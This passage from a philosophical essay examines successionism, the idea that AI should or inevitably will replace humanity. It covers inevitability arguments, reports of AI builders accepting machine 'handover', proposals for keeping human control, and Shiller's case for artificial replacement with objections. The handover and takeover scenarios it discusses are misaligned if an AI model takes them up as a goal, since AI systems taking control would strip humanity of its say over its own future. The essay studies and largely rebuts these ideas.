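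The weaker half of the endorsement claim is only that we shouldn't resist succession. Inevitability supports this half better than the other, because there is no point in trying to prevent what nobody can prevent. But futile resistance would waste effort rather than wrong the machines. And if succession is inevitable, nobody needs to help bring it about.

Whether a forecast about human choices comes true can depend on whether people believe it, unlike a forecast about an eclipse. Suppose ten companies could build superintelligent AI, with no one in charge of them all, and each would stop if it expected the other nine to stop. If they all believe that succession is inevitable, each expects the others to carry on, so all ten carry on and the forecast comes true. If they all expect an agreement to hold, all ten stop, even though they want the same things as before.

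A defender of inevitability can reply that it takes only one group to break an agreement. If 30 groups could build such a system and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. This is a strong argument, but it depends on the number of groups. If only three had the necessary chips and expertise, the chance would be 73 per cent. Governments can influence that number and can make each group more likely to hold back by inspecting its work, so even this version of inevitability depends partly on what people decide.

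In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at a leading company and no longer thinks of what comes next as a decision. He told her that superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and that he saw no future for humanity except permanent rule by a machine that might be kind. He said this wasn't the outcome he preferred but was better than everyone dying, and his work makes his prediction a little more likely to come true.

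Teslo writes that outright successionism doesn't seem popular in San Francisco, although she has overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced us. She more often met a milder view, called "handover", in which humans survive in comfort while an AI decides the direction of civilisation. Her main objection is that most of humanity has never agreed to this, which would be true even if the AI turned out to be kind. Her essay is weak evidence of how common these views are, because she had been in the city for only three weeks and was reporting private conversations.

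Politicians have also begun to treat the outcome as something people can choose. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. Under it, people would be able to tell when an AI was going wrong and step in, developers would have to be open about risks, and independent experts would check their work. It would also aim to keep AI from people who would misuse it.

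The next day, Will Marshall (2026) warned in an opinion piece, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that important decisions across society "could be transferred from humans to machines". Neither man can show that such efforts will succeed, and governments have often failed to keep agreements they needed. But Burnham's proposal would be pointless if the result were already fixed, and nobody has shown that it is.

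### Shiller's argument for replacement

The strongest argument for succession doesn't mention a cosmic process or assume that anything is inevitable. It says that if digital minds would live much better lives than we do, we should let them have the world. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the case in roughly five steps:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
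2. We will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future lives much better, we should make it, even if it changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans would.
5. Once we can build such creatures, we should therefore arrange for humanity to die out and devote our resources to them.

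Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people who each have a well-being of 5, where 10 is the best possible life, or artificial creatures that each score 9 and need a tenth of the resources. There would be 100 billion of the creatures, with a total well-being of 900 billion compared with 50 billion for the humans. Their average would also be higher, so the case for preferring them doesn't depend on thinking that more lives are better.

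Shiller defends the third step, the main moral claim in the argument, by starting from something most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves in a way that leaves future generations a ruined climate. It is harder than it looks to explain why this would be wrong. A decision to keep burning coal would affect where people live and whom they marry, so after a century or two, entirely different people would have been born. If their lives were hard but still worth living, they couldn't complain that the coal had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

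If burning the coal is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a worse future, not because it harms particular people. Shiller argues that if we have a duty not to choose a worse future over a better one, we also have reason to choose the better one. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything unless the benefits can count against the harms.

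A person can condemn the coal burners without accepting all of this. They might think we owe future generations a decent life but not the best life anyone could have. Parents who give their daughter a good childhood haven't done anything wrong, even if they could have had a different and happier child. Shiller, by contrast, builds on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can be expected to have the best life, or one at least as good as the others. People who reject that principle for families have little reason to accept it for a whole species.

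Shiller considers three other objections. The first is that struggle and failure make human lives worth living. He replies that designers could include exactly as much imperfection as was good for their creations, even gambling problems if necessary. Cancer and cruelty do most people no good, but the reply is still odd, because we would think badly of parents who deliberately gave a child a gambling problem, however much the child might learn from it.

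The second objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that repairing human bodies, which didn't evolve to be easy to fix, would be harder than starting again, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain if diversity required them.

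In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth too, since wild animals suffer so much. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reconsider the third step. Shiller says readers can take the whole argument as showing that one of its assumptions must be wrong.

### The claims of people alive now

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of carrying out his proposal, and he thinks people may have a right to bear children if they choose. The human population would shrink with each generation, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty or just "the good and decent thing".

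These limits make the proposal much more humane but very unlikely to work. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 people agreed to have no children, while the remaining 8 million had three children per couple. If their descendants did the same, the population would be back to almost 8 billion after 17 generations, or about 500 years. Natural selection would favour the people who refused. Supporters of complete extinction would therefore eventually have to use force, which Shiller forbids, or accept a world that humans share with machines.

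The last generations may also lose more than he allows. Many people care about what happens after they die, and they plant trees, write books or work on cures that only later generations will enjoy. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could provide a "collective afterlife", a continuing world of human-like lives that gives meaning to our own. If so, the last humans might lose less than we imagine. But this is a reason to create artificial offspring alongside human ones, and it doesn't justify ceasing to have human children.

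People also have a claim to take part in the decision, because a policy can be good for those it affects and still wrong them if nobody consults them. This matters less in Shiller's version, where everyone may refuse, than in the race between companies that Teslo describes, where a few thousand people could decide for everyone else.

### Doubt about machine consciousness

If the new creatures felt nothing, replacing humans with them would be a catastrophic mistake. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a real mind. But he argues that people who rely on this doubt haven't answered the moral question, and that better science might one day remove the doubt.

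In the earlier example, humans had a total well-being of 50 billion, and the artificial creatures had 900 billion if they were conscious. Someone who multiplied value by probability would prefer replacement once the chance of consciousness passed 50 ÷ 900, or about 6 per cent, and would therefore accept a 94 per cent chance of a world in which nobody felt anything. Many readers will see this as a reason not to make such decisions by multiplication alone, particularly when no one would be left to correct a mistake.

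The delay from waiting would also be short by comparison. The Earth may stay habitable for complex life for another billion years. If researchers needed a century to find out whether the machines were conscious, that would be one ten-millionth of the time available. So even someone who accepted Shiller's moral principle would have good reason to keep humanity going until the doubt was resolved.

In the second step of his argument, Shiller assumes that designers could choose a creature's psychological traits and make it caring, wise and emotionally stable. But today's developers train a model and then test how it behaves, which gives them much less control. His conclusion applies only to creatures he describes as having better lives than ours, and we can't assume that the AIs most likely to replace us would be among them.

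### Speciesism and loyalty to one's own kind

Even if everyone knew that the new creatures would be conscious and happy, many people would still prefer a human future. Page called this attitude speciesist, and Shiller thinks our attachment to our species is a bias like favouring our own sex or race.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for giving someone's interests less weight just because they belong to another species. Peter Singer took up the term and argued that a given amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it. He didn't think this required treating everyone the same, since a pig has no interest in learning to read. The principle would also apply to a digital mind that could suffer.

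But a person can accept all of that and still oppose replacement. If a small nation were asked to stop having children so that happier people from elsewhere could eventually live on its land, its citizens could refuse simply because they didn't want to disappear as a people. They wouldn't have to think that foreigners' pain counted for less than theirs. Similarly, parents who spend more on their own children than on strangers' don't usually believe that their own are more valuable.

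The kind of loyalty Bernard Williams defended has limits. Parents may buy their daughter a bicycle with money that could have helped a stranger, but they may not steal one for her from another child. Loyalty therefore gives people a better reason to refuse to create their replacements than to mistreat digital minds that already exist. If there were billions of digital minds with lives of their own, humans would need a much better defence for keeping all the Earth's energy for themselves.

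Shiller could reply that refusing to create happier beings also means choosing a worse future. That is true if only the total well-being in the future matters. Someone who thinks it is also legitimate to care about particular things, such as one's family, language and species, will accept some loss of total well-being to keep them. Neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts, but complete indifference to the size of the loss would be hard to defend.

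The evolutionary argument against loyalty to humanity, if it works, also undermines Shiller's reason for replacing us. Some people think this argument settles the dispute, because selection gave us our attachment to our own kind and we would have it whether or not it was justified. The philosopher Sharon Street makes a much more general version of the argument, which Lott summarises. She says selection shaped our basic values to help us reproduce, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they also matched moral truths that exist independently of us. Her argument applies to almost all our values, including the belief that happiness is good, which Shiller's reason depends on.

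Lott also describes a reply by David Enoch, who thinks evolution led us to believe that our survival is good because the belief was useful, but that the belief is also true. This would rescue some of our values, but it would give successionists little support.

### What evolutionary language adds

None of Shiller's five steps depends on where humans came from, so his argument would be just as strong if we had not evolved. He mentions evolution as a reason to be dissatisfied with ourselves. Selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, he says, and many of those traits make us miserable. In his account, the new creatures would be better because people, unlike natural selection, would have designed them for well-being.

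Calling such creatures "the next stage of evolution" therefore gives no further reason to want them. The phrase applies equally well to a conscious, contented civilisation and to programs that feel nothing and multiply because no one managed to delete them. It can even weaken the argument, because a person who welcomes whatever comes next has no grounds for insisting on Shiller's conditions.

Evolutionary theory is more useful in the modest role Moore allowed it, as a guide to what is likely to happen. If Dan Hendrycks is right that competition can spread traits nobody wanted, the AIs that win a race between companies may be quite different from those Shiller hopes for. People who want good successors would then have a particular reason not to let selection determine what those successors are like.
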